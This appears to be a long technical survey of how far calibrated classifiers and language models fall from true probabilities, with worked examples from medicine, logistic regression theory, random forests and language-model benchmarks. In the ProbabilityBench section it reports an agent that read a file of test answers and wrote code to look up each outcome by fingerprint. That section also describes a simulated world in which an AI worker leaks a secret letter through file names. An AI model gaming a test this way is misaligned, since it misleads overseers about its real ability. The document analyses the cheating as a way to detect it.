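Medical statisticians have separate names for zero calibration error and correct probabilities. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

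| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the overall share of positives. |
| Weak | In addition, the predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate overall. |
| Moderate | S = C for every prediction. |
| Strong | S = Q for every combination of the predictors in the model. |

A model that predicts 0.8 for a and b and 0.1 for c and d has the correct average, 0.45, so it meets the requirement for the mean level. Kull and Flach complain that some authors call a model calibrated when only its average is right. The model fails the next requirement, weak calibration, because its predictions are too extreme. To test weak calibration, a tester fits a straight line that predicts the log-odds of the label from the log-odds of the prediction, and checks that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. The overconfident predictions S = σ(4U) would have a slope of 0.5.

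Van Calster and colleagues agree that strong calibration would be best for individual patients, but call it utopian. It would require the model to have the correct mathematical form, with every interaction between predictors right and no errors in the estimated coefficients. They warn that aiming for it leads to overly complicated models that fit chance patterns in the data.

It is also very hard to check. In their simulations, four predictors with three levels each gave 81 kinds of patient. With 10,000 patients for developing the model and another 10,000 for testing it, the observed rates differed visibly from the predictions, even though the model had the correct form. With 10 million for each, the match was nearly perfect. We would expect such differences by chance in the smaller sample, because 10,000 patients leave about 123 of each kind, and a share based on 123 patients has a standard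 error of up to 0.045.

Their main argument for settling for moderate calibration is that decisions based on such a model do no harm on average. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t. The threshold reflects their view that treating a healthy person does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as treating a sick person does good. The net benefit per person is then

net benefit = (true positives − false positives · t/(1 − t)) / n.

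If S = C, treating people with prediction s contributes, per person,

s − (1 − s) · t/(1 − t) = (s − t)/(1 − t).

This is zero or positive for everyone the doctors treat, and it would be negative for everyone else. Using the model therefore works at least as well as treating nobody or treating everybody. In the table, the four kinds of input are four kinds of patient.

| Threshold | Treat nobody | Treat everybody | Model B | Model A | True probabilities |
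|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 0.75, using Model B does harm, because doctors who trust its prediction of 0.8 treat a group in which only 70 per cent are sick. Doctors who use Model A avoid this harm, as the proof guarantees, but they also leave patients of kind a untreated, who would benefit from treatment because their true risk is 0.9.

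The guarantee covers only the average over everyone with the same prediction. At a threshold of 0.60, doctors who follow Model A treat both kinds of patient, a and b. Patients of kind b, whose true risk is 0.5, would be better off without treatment, since the contribution from each of them is (0.5 − 0.6)/0.4 = −0.25. Moderate calibration is a reasonable minimum for a hospital that wants a model to do more good than harm overall, but an individual patient's true risk may still differ from the predicted risk.

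Verma and colleagues make a related case for the usual definition. People who weigh the outcomes of a decision differently can all use the same calibrated predictions as if they were true probabilities, each with their own threshold. The resulting decisions are optimal on average, according to a theorem the paper cites. "Optimal" here must mean optimal among rules that use only the prediction, since the true probabilities give a better result at both thresholds in the table.

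However it is defined, a "calibration error" calculated from predictions and labels alone estimates the distance between S and C. It can show that probabilities are wrong but not that they are right. When the generator is known, the term can also mean the distance between S and Q. For Model A, the calibration error would be 0 under the first meaning and 0.15 under the second, so a reader has to check whether a paper compares each prediction with the average over a group or with the true probability of the individual input.

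### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration, a standard between S = C and S = Q, requires a model to be calibrated overall and within each of many groups. The groups may overlap, as "women" and "people over 60" do. Perez-Lebel and colleagues credit the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018), who extended earlier work on fairness from a few groups to every subgroup that a computer can identify efficiently from the inputs.

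Suppose kinds a and c are younger patients and kinds b and d are older ones. Model A is calibrated overall but not within either group.

| Prediction | Share of positives, younger | Share of positives, older |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The model underestimates every younger patient's risk and overestimates every older patient's. A correction based on both the prediction and the age group would fix this. Here it would recover all four true probabilities, because each combination of prediction and age group contains only one kind of patient. Usually, some combinations would still contain patients with different true probabilities, and some grouping loss would remain.

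The strictness of multicalibration depends on the choice of groups. It is ordinary calibration if the only group is the whole population, and it requires S = Q if every distinct input is its own group. Narrower groups bring the requirement closer to S = Q but leave fewer labels for each comparison. With 10,000 test cases, ten bins and 50 separate groups of equal size, there are about 20 cases for each combination of bin and group. For predictions near 0.5, chance would then produce an average gap of about 0.09 even if every prediction were exactly right.

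## How close do trained classifiers come to the true probabilities?

Trained classifiers can come very close to the true probabilities where they have plenty of training data. The gap can be large when data are scarce relative to the number of features, or when an input lies far from the training data. The gap can be calculated for simple models.

### Overconfidence in a model of the right form

Logistic regression multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability with the function σ. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) study it under very favorable conditions in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. The true probabilities also come from a logistic model, Q = σ(w · x), where w is the list of true weights and the features x have independent standard normal distributions. The learner estimates weights ŵ from n labeled cases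 by minimizing the log loss, and predicts S = σ(ŵ · x). With unlimited data, ŵ would equal w and every prediction would equal the true probability.

With limited data, the predictions are too extreme. Bai and colleagues prove that if n and d are both large and d/n is small, then for any prediction p above one half

p − C ≈ c_p · d/n,

where c_p is a positive number that depends on p and on the size of the true weights. Predictions below one half are too low by the same rule.

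The cause is that the fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the training labels. This makes them too large on average. In an example with many features in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018), they are about 1.5 times their true size. The chance patterns also turn the weights away from the right direction. A high fitted sum is then partly due to errors in the weights, and the true sum tends to be closer to zero. Write |w| for the length of the list of weights, and θ for the angle between w and ŵ. Among inputs with prediction p, the true log-odds have a normal distribution with

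mean = (|w| / |ŵ|) · cos θ · log(p / (1 − p))

standard deviation = |w| · sin θ.

C is the average of σ over this distribution.

Suppose |w| = 1 and there are 100 features and 10,000 training cases. The fitted weights are typically about 3 per cent too long and point about 12 degrees away from the true ones. A prediction of 0.75 has log-odds of 1.10, but the inputs that receive it have true log-odds with a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.21. C is about 0.736, so the model is overconfident by about 0.014. About two thirds of these inputs have a Q between 0.70 and 0.78, so the error on a single input is usually larger than the calibration error.

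The two errors also shrink at different rates. The overconfidence is proportional to d/n, while the scatter of Q around C is proportional to √(d/n). Quadrupling the training data therefore cuts the overconfidence to a quarter but only halves the scatter. As the training set grows, the error that a test with labels detects shrinks faster than the error in the model's individual predictions.

The theory describes realistic sample sizes well. In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 training cases, Bai and colleagues found that models were overconfident throughout and followed the theoretical curve closely. They also tested real inputs, using 25,000 small photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers and belonging to one of five classes. They fitted a logistic model to the real labels, drew new labels from its probabilities, and trained a second logistic model on those. The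 second model had the right form because a logistic model had generated its labels, yet it was more overconfident than the first.

Not every model is overconfident. Replacing σ with a curve specially designed to bend upward just above one half makes the fitted model slightly underconfident, though in the simulation only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

### What an ideal learner could achieve

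Some of this error is unavoidable, because no learner can find the true weights from limited data. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) calculate how much in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, by comparing logistic regression with an ideal Bayesian learner. This learner is given the exact description of the generator except for the weights, and it averages over all weights that fit the training data.

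They prove that the ideal learner is calibrated at every prediction, but its predictions can still be far from Q on individual inputs. In one of their settings, with ten training cases per feature, their formulas imply that when the ideal learner predicts 0.75, the true probability is between 0.58 and 0.91 for about two thirds of the inputs.

In this setting, logistic regression is wrong on 17.4 per cent of new cases, which is close to the ideal learner's 17.3 per cent. A predictor that has the true weights is wrong on 14.8 per cent. But logistic regression is clearly overconfident, which the error rate does not measure.

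The overconfidence is most severe when some choice of weights separates the training labels perfectly. In a noisier setting, this happens below about 2.4 training cases per feature. Increasing such weights always lowers the training loss, so they grow without limit and push nearly all predictions toward 0 or 1. The few inputs that still receive a prediction of 0.75 lie almost exactly on the model's boundary between the classes, where half of the inputs are positive, so the model is overconfident by 0.25 there. With many more training cases, the gap falls to about 0.001 but not to zero, because Clarté and colleagues fit a logistic curve to labels generated from a slightly different curve.

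People usually add a penalty for large weights. A weak penalty leaves the model overconfident and a strong one makes it underconfident. Clarté and colleagues compared choosing the penalty's strength by error rate and by log loss on held-out data. Choosing by log loss gave better calibration in most settings. They also examined, in some settings, how much the ideal learner's probabilities varied among inputs to which the model gave the same prediction, and this variation was larger when the strength was chosen by log loss. The better-calibrated model was therefore not necessarily closer to the ideal learner's probabilities on individual inputs.

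Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, show that the angle θ determines how to correct a fitted model's predictions. The further ŵ points from w, the more the predictions must move toward the overall share of positives. No other correction based only on the model's score comes closer to Q on average. They also prove, for a curve that closely resembles the logistic one, that Platt scaling, an older method that fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds of the predictions, reaches the same result with enough held-out data.

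Li and Sur tested this on real inputs with simulated labels. For a linear model trained on 300 photographs with 512 features each, the binned ECE was 0.124. It fell to 0.020 with the angle-based correction, and to 0.056 with Platt scaling on 100 held-out labels or 0.026 with 500. The 0.020 is optimistic because they used the true angle, after finding that estimates of it were unstable on real inputs. As with any recalibration, the grouping loss remains.

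### Six learning methods on two data sets

For more flexible models there are no such formulas, so researchers have to train the models and compare their predictions with Q. Grefsrud and colleagues did this for six methods. Their dataset A is the one described earlier, in which Q depends only on the distance r from the origin. Dataset B has the same design, but both classes have shape 3, with scale 2 for class 1 and scale 4 for class 2. The factor r² cancels, which leaves

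Q / (1 − Q) = 8 e^(−r/4), or log-odds = ln 8 − r/4.

Four of the methods use neural networks. The first averages 20 separately trained networks. The second does the same but pushes half of the networks toward each class, so that their predictions differ where data are scarce. The third, evidential learning, trains a network to output a distribution over possible probabilities. The fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network 200 times with random parts switched off and averages the results.

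The other two are Bayesian methods from statistics. A Gaussian process classifier assumes that the probability changes smoothly with the input and returns to one half far from the data. A Dirichlet process mixture models the joint distribution of inputs and classes as a weighted sum of simple distributions, then calculates the class probability from it.

Grefsrud and colleagues trained each method on seven sets of 250 to 10,000 points and tested it on 10,000 other points. They trained every network 20 times and kept the run or runs with the lowest log loss on 5,000 validation points. This probably overstates how well the networks with the smallest training sets would perform in practice, because a user with only 250 labeled points would not have another 5,000 for choosing among runs.

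All six methods came reasonably close to the true curve where data were plentiful, up to about r = 30 in dataset A and r = 20 in dataset B. Because Q is the same in every direction, any variation in the predictions at a given distance is an error. This variation shrank as the training set grew, and the predictions settled around the true values.

The summary measures also improved with more data, but they were noisy and did not always rank the methods in the same order. For example, a network with a lower log loss sometimes did worse on another measure. Results also depended on the dataset. The Gaussian process scored better than many of the other methods on dataset A, and worse on dataset B.

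The plots of predictions against the true curve are better evidence than the Wasserstein distance, which may have been computed without pairing each prediction with its true probability. The plots show the predicted and true probabilities at the same distance.

Dataset B has the same kind of mismatch between stated densities and reported accuracy as dataset A. The densities imply a Bayes accuracy of 72.0 per cent, but the paper gives an optimal accuracy of 73.88 per cent on the validation set, which is about three standard errors higher. The paper also describes class 1 as dominant at large distances, but under the stated parameters class 2 dominates there. The labels may be swapped, but the exact parameters are uncertain, so the general pattern of the results is more trustworthy than small differences between methods.

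### Beyond the bulk of the data

About 6 per cent of points lie beyond r = 30 in dataset A, and about as many beyond r = 20 in dataset B. In these tails, the networks matched the true probabilities almost perfectly in dataset B, but not in dataset A, where their predictions for class 1 were first too low and then too high.

The reason probably lies in how the networks extrapolate. They are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, so along any straight line away from the data its log-odds eventually become a linear function of distance. In dataset B the true log-odds are also linear in r, so a network that has learned the right slope can continue it correctly. In dataset A they are

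ln 0.5625 + 2 ln r − r/3,

which is curved. A straight line with the right value and slope at r = 10 would give class 1 a probability of 0.12 at r = 30, where the true value is 0.02. A network can bend where it has data, so its error need not be this large, but beyond its last bend it has the same problem. The good result in dataset B therefore depends on a match between the network and the generator that may not exist elsewhere.

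The predictions of the two Bayesian methods moved toward one half in both tails, where the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1. This worsened their scores there.

Grefsrud and colleagues also examined two sets of 130 inputs, one at distances of 80 to 120 and the other at 700 to 1,000. Given the stated densities, 10,000 training points would include about one beyond r = 80 in dataset A and almost certainly none in dataset B. In another experiment, they gave both classes the same distribution, so Q was 0.5 everywhere.

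| Method | Datasets A and B, far from the data | Identical classes, far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Both network ensembles, dropout | about 1 for one class, almost no reported uncertainty | varied greatly with direction and training settings |
| Evidential network | about 1 in B, erratic around 0.9 in A | 0.5 with some settings, but almost no reported uncertainty |
| Gaussian process | about 0.5, high uncertainty | about 0.5, uncertainty near zero with more data |
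| Dirichlet process mixture | about 0.5 with little data, closer to 1 with more | about 0.5, high uncertainty |
| True probability | almost exactly 0 or 1 | 0.5 |

In datasets A and B, the networks look best when judged by their distance from Q. At r = 80 the less likely class has a probability of less than one in ten million, so a prediction of 0.5 is off by almost 0.5. The networks' good result assumes that they favored the class that dominates there, as the paper's description of the data suggests. Grefsrud and colleagues nevertheless count the extreme predictions as a failure, because the training data contain almost no evidence about such distant points. They want a method to predict 0.5 there and report high uncertainty.

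The disagreement is over whether predictions should match the true probability or what the training data can justify. The experiment with identical classes supports Grefsrud and colleagues. If the networks' confidence came from evidence about the classes, it should have vanished when the classes were the same. Instead, most of their predictions depended on arbitrary training choices. Linear extrapolation also explains this result. If the log-odds rise by only 0.01 per unit of distance, they rise by 10 over a distance of 1,000, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.99995.

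Replacing the ReLUs with bounded-output units did not solve the problem. Predictions far away then levelled off at about 0.8 on average, but varied widely with direction. Other training settings sometimes gave less extreme predictions, but mostly in networks that did worse on ordinary test points.

Grefsrud and colleagues tested a few of the available methods on three simple two-dimensional data sets, and they warn that their results "should not be generalized beyond this scope". They advise scientists to build artificial data that resemble their own data. The resemblance probably has to extend to the tails, since a test on dataset B alone would have made the networks' extrapolation look reliable.

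### Random forests and medical risks

Random forests, which are popular for predicting medical risks, can classify well and still give poor probabilities. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) contains a simulated example in which a forest reaches the Bayes error even though its probability estimates are "catastrophically poor".

Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, noticed that a random forest for diagnosing ovarian tumors was almost perfect on its training patients, which usually indicates overfitting, but still did about as well as other models on new patients. To find out why, they simulated patients with known risks. The true model was a logistic regression with 4 or 16 predictors, and 20 per cent of patients had the outcome. They varied the predictors, the size of the training set (200 or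 4,000 patients) and the depth of the trees, which gave 192 scenarios. For each scenario they trained 1,000 forests and tested them on 100,000 patients.

The median mean squared error of the predicted risks was 0.008, or a typical error of about 0.09 for a single patient. That is large for an outcome with an average risk of 0.2. Across scenarios, the mean squared error ranged from almost zero to 0.045, and the highest value corresponds to a typical error of 0.21. Variation between training sets (median 0.005) usually contributed more to the error than systematic bias (median 0.002).

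The forests' ability to rank patients suffered less. Barreñada and colleagues measured it by the AUC, the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. The median loss in AUC compared with the true risks was only 0.025. In plots of real patient data, they saw that the forests had learned "spikes of probability" around individual training patients with the outcome. An isolated spike does little harm to the ranking because few new patients fall on it, but a patient who does gets a predicted risk that is much too high.

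Forests also err differently from logistic regression. Their calibration slope, which is below 1 for overconfident predictions and above 1 for underconfident ones, ranged from 0.45 to 2.34 on new patients. More training data raised the slope, even in forests where it was already above 1, so these became more underconfident. With more data, the slope for logistic regression approaches 1, at least when the model's form is correct. A slope of 1 for a forest may only mean that tendencies toward overconfidence and underconfidence happen to cancel out.

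Barreñada and colleagues conclude that the common advice to grow trees to full depth is wrong when the aim is to estimate probabilities. They fixed the forests' settings instead of tuning them, so forests could achieve lower errors than these. The true risks also followed a logistic model without interactions, which a logistic regression could have represented exactly. The simulation therefore cannot show whether forests or logistic regression would come closer to the risks of real patients.

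## How close do language models come to the true probabilities?

Language models can come fairly close to the true probabilities when the prompt contains the numbers needed to calculate them. When they have to learn the probabilities from a few dozen examples, they are often far off, and more examples sometimes make their estimates worse. Small networks trained on one type of puzzle can match an ideal learner almost exactly but fail on puzzles that look only slightly harder.

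These findings concern different abilities. If the prompt says that an urn holds seven red balls and three blue ones, a model can compute that the probability of red is 0.7. If the prompt only lists earlier draws from the urn, the model has to estimate the probability from them and report it. If the prompt asks the model to draw a ball, the model has to sample, answering "red" in about 70 per cent of repetitions. A model that answers "red" every time samples badly, even if it correctly reports a probability of 0.7.

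### Three simulated worlds

Dai and colleagues designed ProbabilityBench to test how well models estimate probabilities from examples. Each case is a short memo from one of three simulated worlds. The model must give the probability that a committee will accept a paper, that an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in the file name of a report, or that a company will default on its debt within a year.

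In the peer-review world, a paper has eight qualities, such as novelty and technical validity, each at one of three levels. The committee's score is a weighted sum of these levels, plus bonuses for two combinations of strengths. The weights depend on whether the paper is theoretical, empirical or applied. The committee accepts the paper if the score plus a random adjustment reaches 11.5, but it always rejects papers with a serious flaw in validity. In the credit world, a company defaults if its cash and access to new loans, plus a random adjustment, fall short of what it owes. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant facts that aren't marked as irrelevant, such as a paper's number of tables or a company's number of employees.

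One memo from the secret-letter world is about an error report with the identifier bygo-uzdl-bvqu-hrjt. In error reports, a worker who leaks the letter puts it at position 13, where this identifier has an h. According to the memo, the secret letter is one of the eight letters from a to h, so Q is 0.76 by the formula given earlier. The rule about positions isn't in the memo, so a model has to discover it from examples.

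Turning a list of facts into text could change the true probability. Write X for the visible facts and T for the text. Dai and colleagues require two conditions:

- The text reveals nothing about the outcome beyond the facts, so P(Y | T, X) = P(Y | X).
- A reader can recover all the facts from the text, so P(Y | T) = P(Y | T, X).

Together the two conditions give P(Y | T) = P(Y | X) = Q. A writer who knew that a company had defaulted might choose gloomier words, which would violate the first condition. A memo that used "adequate" for both moderate and strong cash generation would violate the second, and the true probability given the memo would then be an average over the two kinds of company. Fixed templates satisfy both conditions. Memos that a language model composed freely would read more naturally, but someone would have to show that they also satisfy both conditions.

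Each world has three settings, which differ in how much the memo leaves out. The table gives the exact Bayes errors.

| World | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.034 (all eight qualities visible) | 0.091 (novelty hidden) | 0.109 (validity hidden too) |
| Secret letter | 0.019 (letter known) | 0.074 (up to 4 candidates) | 0.145 (up to 8 candidates) |
| Credit risk | 0.026 (all eight factors visible) | 0.108 (cash buffer hidden) | 0.167 (upcoming repayments hidden too) |

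The random adjustments account for only a small part of the error in the Medium setting. Without them, the error would still be 0.075 in peer review and 0.099 in credit risk.

### Sixteen models with 25 examples

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models. Eight are generative models, which write their probability as text. The other eight are decision models, also called System One models after the fast, automatic thinking that Daniel Kahneman calls System 1. A decision model receives a description and a question with a fixed type of answer, and returns probabilities for the possible answers without writing any text. The first decision model was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent it 346,009 requests for less than 10 dollars in total.

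TypeSafe AI describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated. Most tests of such models use labels. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average binned ECE of 4.5 per cent, with 15 bins, for a later version of Jev. *TypedBench* (2026) compares the binned ECE of decision models with the value that chance alone would produce. Neither result measures the distance between S and Q.

In ProbabilityBench, each model received 25 memos with their outcomes, followed by a new memo without one, all from the Medium setting. Each world had 900 new cases, in three separately drawn sets of 300. The generative models GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest average KL divergence, GPT-5.6 Terra in peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other two worlds.

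Decision models did better when price was also considered. In 14 results, no other model in the same world was both cheaper and more accurate, and ten of those results came from decision models. This is partly because decision models are cheap. Jev costs about $0.04 per million input tokens and nothing for output, while GPT-5.6 Terra costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The comparison also depends on settings, since the two most accurate models reasoned before answering, while four of the other generative models had reasoning switched off. Dai and colleagues ranked the models by their averages and did not claim that the differences were statistically significant.

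A separate experiment varied the number of examples given to two models. In peer review, Jev's KL divergence fell from 0.248 nats without examples to 0.203 with 50, while the KL divergence of GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, rose from 0.199 to 0.411. In credit risk, examples helped both models, but they helped Jev more. In the secret-letter world, examples made little difference to Jev, and Luna did best without any.

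A model that ignores the memo and always predicts the base rate provides a baseline for these numbers. Its KL divergence is the entropy of the outcome minus the average entropy given the memo. In peer review, the base rate is 0.241, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.797 bits. The average entropy given the memo is 0.280 bits, so the KL divergence is 0.517 bits, or 0.36 nats. The same calculation gives 0.47 nats for the secret letter and 0.30 nats for credit risk.

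With 50 examples, Jev therefore eliminated a little over 40 per cent of the avoidable loss of a constant prediction. Luna did about as well without examples, but with 50 it did worse than the constant prediction. Even a model that always answered with the share of accepted papers among the 50 examples would have scored only about 0.37. The cause of Luna's decline is unclear. A few answers of exactly 0 or 1 were not responsible, because none of Luna's peer-review answers was extreme enough to be clipped. Luna may have given too much weight to chance patterns among the examples.

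Models could not have reached a KL divergence of zero in peer review or credit risk. Fifty examples cover combinations of factors that make up only about 4 per cent of cases in the High setting of peer review, and 1 per cent in credit risk. Even an ideal learner's predictions would differ from Q, but we cannot calculate by how much without deciding which worlds were plausible before seeing the examples. We can use the scores to rank models, but not to tell how much of a model's error comes from poor learning rather than a lack of evidence.

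The secret-letter world is different because its rule is simple enough to find. GPT-5.6 Luna was also the agent described earlier that wrote a perfect program for the Low setting from 50 examples. As an agent, it could write and run code, and it had the exact secret letter. When it answered directly in the Medium setting, examples did not help.

### How Q exposes memorized answers

Some agents in ProbabilityBench could read the test answers. In one run, Luna had to write a program that predicts defaults in the Low setting of the credit world. Dai and colleagues gave it 50 training cases and a file with the 500 test cases and their outcomes, and told it to maximize accuracy on exactly those test cases. The program it wrote calculates a digital fingerprint of each memo, uses it to look up the outcome in the file, and predicts 0.99 for a default and 0.01 otherwise.

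| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Realized accuracy | 100% |
| Bayes accuracy on the same cases | 97.5% |
| Expected accuracy | 96.1% |

A Bayes accuracy of 97.5 per cent means that about 12.5 of the 500 companies should have the less likely outcome. A program written without access to the answers would get all 500 right with a probability of at most e^(−12.5), or less than one in 200,000. On ordinary data, a score of 100 per cent might mean only that the task is easy.

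Copied labels have an expected accuracy below the Bayes accuracy because they are sometimes the less likely class. If Q is 0.9, always predicting the more likely class gives an expected accuracy of 0.9. A copied label is positive with probability 0.9 and negative with probability 0.1, so its expected accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Even so, 96.1 per cent greatly overstates what the program had learned. Most copied labels are the more likely outcome, so copying them still gives high expected accuracy. When Dai and colleagues removed the file, the program fell back on a crude points system, 81 of its predictions changed, and its accuracy dropped to 83.8 per cent. Removing the file would not have exposed the program described earlier, which had eleven hard-coded exceptions, but testing on new cases would expose both.

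Programs written without access to the answers fell furthest short of the Bayes accuracy in the Low settings of peer review and credit risk. Outcomes in these settings are the most predictable in principle, but predicting them requires learning how all eight factors combine.

### Computing a probability from stated numbers

Models don't need to learn from examples in Sys1Cal-v1, because each prompt contains everything needed to calculate the answer. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) built it from 92 problems in 365 versions. The easiest state the probability. Others require calculating it from counts, combining several probabilities, or applying Bayes' rule one or more times. One problem gives 74 cases with both A and B, and 79 with B but not A. The model must find the probability of A given B, which is 74/(74 + 79) = 0.484.

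Jev can answer in three ways. It can give the probability that a statement is true, choose between "True" and "False" with a probability for each, or place the statement on a scale, here with ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". Porcedda converted the scale to a probability by averaging over the levels. The other model, SemIf, is open-source and can only answer in the second way. The table gives the mean absolute difference between S and Q, and the mean difference between answers to equivalent versions of a problem.

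| Model and type of answer | Mean absolute error | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability of a statement | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, ten-level scale | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, True or False | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, True or False | 0.371 | 0.117 |

If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. By that standard, Jev's choices are barely informative as probabilities, and SemIf's are worse than always answering 0.5. Dai and colleagues used the first type of answer, which was the most accurate. Porcedda asked every question ten times and averaged the results, so the average error of a single answer is at least as large as the error in the table.

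The versions of a problem differ only in presentation. One version might describe an urn with 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, another might use 80,000 and 20,000, and a third might show a table with 40 and 10. The answer is 0.8 each time. A model that gives different answers must be wrong on at least one version, and even someone who did not know Q could see the inconsistency.

In its choices, Jev consistently gives "True" a probability that is much too high when the true probability is above one half. Porcedda suggests that Jev has a third state, "uncertain", which the choice format leaves out. Suppose the probabilities are 0.400 for true, 0.367 for uncertain and 0.233 for false. Dropping "uncertain" and rescaling the other two gives 0.400/0.633 = 0.632 for "True". Someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds one half would act on 0.632 but not on 0.400.

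Reversing this distortion is a useful correction. It reduces the error of the choices from 0.236 to 0.120, though Porcedda fitted and tested it on the same problems. The evidence for a hidden third state is weaker, because many other curves could describe the distortion. Porcedda also presents the third state as a description of Jev's behavior, not as proof of how Jev works internally. The average score of 0.931 out of 1 is not comparable with the other results, because it measures whether Q lies in or near an interval. The intervals are 0.29 wide on average, and an interval from 0 to 1 would always get a perfect score.

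### Small networks and the ideal prediction

Bayesian wind tunnels address the problem that ProbabilityBench leaves unsolved, because their designers choose the prior and can calculate what an ideal learner would predict from the same evidence. The networks are transformers, like most language models, but they are tiny and trained only for the task.

In the pairing task of *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, a network with 2.7 million parameters learns the partners of 20 symbols one at a time. On 2,000 new pairings, the entropy of its predictions differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average. For symbols it had not yet seen in the sequence, the KL divergence was 0.0008 nats.

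A second task uses a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. Each sequence uses new probabilities, which the network receives at the start. The network then has to update its estimate of the state and make predictions. On sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training, the average entropy error was 0.000075 bits. The error grew steadily on longer sequences, to 0.013 bits with 30 steps and 0.029 bits with 50.

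The paper's two figures for the second task are inconsistent. It gives a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities) of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, the average distance cannot exceed 0.0074, the square root of half the average KL divergence. At least one of the figures must be wrong, although either would mean that the model's prediction error is small.

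Other types of network did worse. LSTMs, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, handled the pairing task but had an error of 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov task. Simple feedforward networks failed at both tasks. However, the transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, about 650 times that of the other transformer, which had almost the same number of parameters but a setup chosen for the task. Moderate differences in error between designs may therefore reflect how well each network was configured.

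*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* adds uncertainty about the type of rule. A pairing of 16 symbols is either arbitrary or a shift, which adds the same number to every symbol and starts again at 0 after 15. The two types are equally likely. Suppose the network has seen 3 → 7 and 10 → 14, which both fit a shift by 4. The first pair says nothing about the type. The second was certain under the shift and had a probability of 1/15 under an arbitrary pairing, so the odds are now 15 to 1. If the next symbol is 5, the ideal probability for 9 is

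15/16 + 1/16 × 1/14 ≈ 0.94,

where the second term covers the chance that an arbitrary pairing has the same result.

Transformers learned this well, with an entropy error of 0.12 bits at 2.8 million parameters and 0.005 bits at 152 million. They failed when the symbols had new meanings in every sequence, even though each sequence began with a key. The error was 1.28 bits, and 1.17 bits even with 316 million parameters. They had no difficulty with arbitrary symbols whose meanings stayed the same, and they could learn to read the key when that was their only task. But when a network had to use the key and then add, it was right only 18.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for guessing.

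Rules without arithmetic did not have this problem. When the structured type was a set of swaps, so that 3 → 7 implies 7 → 3, the error was about 0.01 bits whether or not meanings changed. The networks failed to learn rules that multiply by one number and add another, even with fixed meanings, and the error was 1.1 bits at both 2.8 and 25 million parameters. Better training might help. A schedule that began with mostly structured examples had sped up learning of the shift, but it was not tested on these rules.

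The paper also tested five commercial language models on the swap task, all older than the Claude, Gemini and GPT models in ProbabilityBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest entropy error, 0.55 bits, but its implied probability that the rule was a set of swaps was off by 0.50 on average, the largest error of the five. GPT-4o had a slightly larger entropy error, 0.60 bits, but its implied probability was off by only 0.18 on average.

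These measurements are rough, partly because the researchers estimated the probabilities for Claude and Gemini from only 20 answers per question. If 12 answers were equally likely, entropy calculated from 20 draws would be nearly half a bit too low on average. For OpenAI's models, they had only the five most likely answers. Neither limit applies to models with public weights. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses the full output distribution of Qwen 3.5-9B, one such model, to calculate its KL divergence from the exact predictions of hidden Markov models.

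### Sampling from a known distribution

When a model has to sample, no single answer is right or wrong, so we test whether many answers to the same request have the right distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the probability that two independent answers match. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the match probability should be 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that uses 0.9 and 0.1 repeats itself too often (0.82), and one that uses 0.5 and 0.5 varies too much (0.50).

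Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks on each of two artificial languages with known next-token probabilities. With little data, the networks' diversity could be too high or too low, and with more data it approached that of the language. They also prove that the difference in matching probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence. As with entropy, a network can match the language's diversity and still have the wrong probabilities.

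In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to sample better. They prompted the models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. They compared two training methods.

The soft-target method gives the model the exact probability of every possible next token. Suppose the possible outputs are 12, 15 and 30, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model generates one digit at a time. The first digit should be 1 or 3 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6. Training minimizes the KL divergence from these targets. The hard-target method instead trains the model on outputs sampled from the distribution, so the model has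 to learn the probabilities from how often each output occurs.

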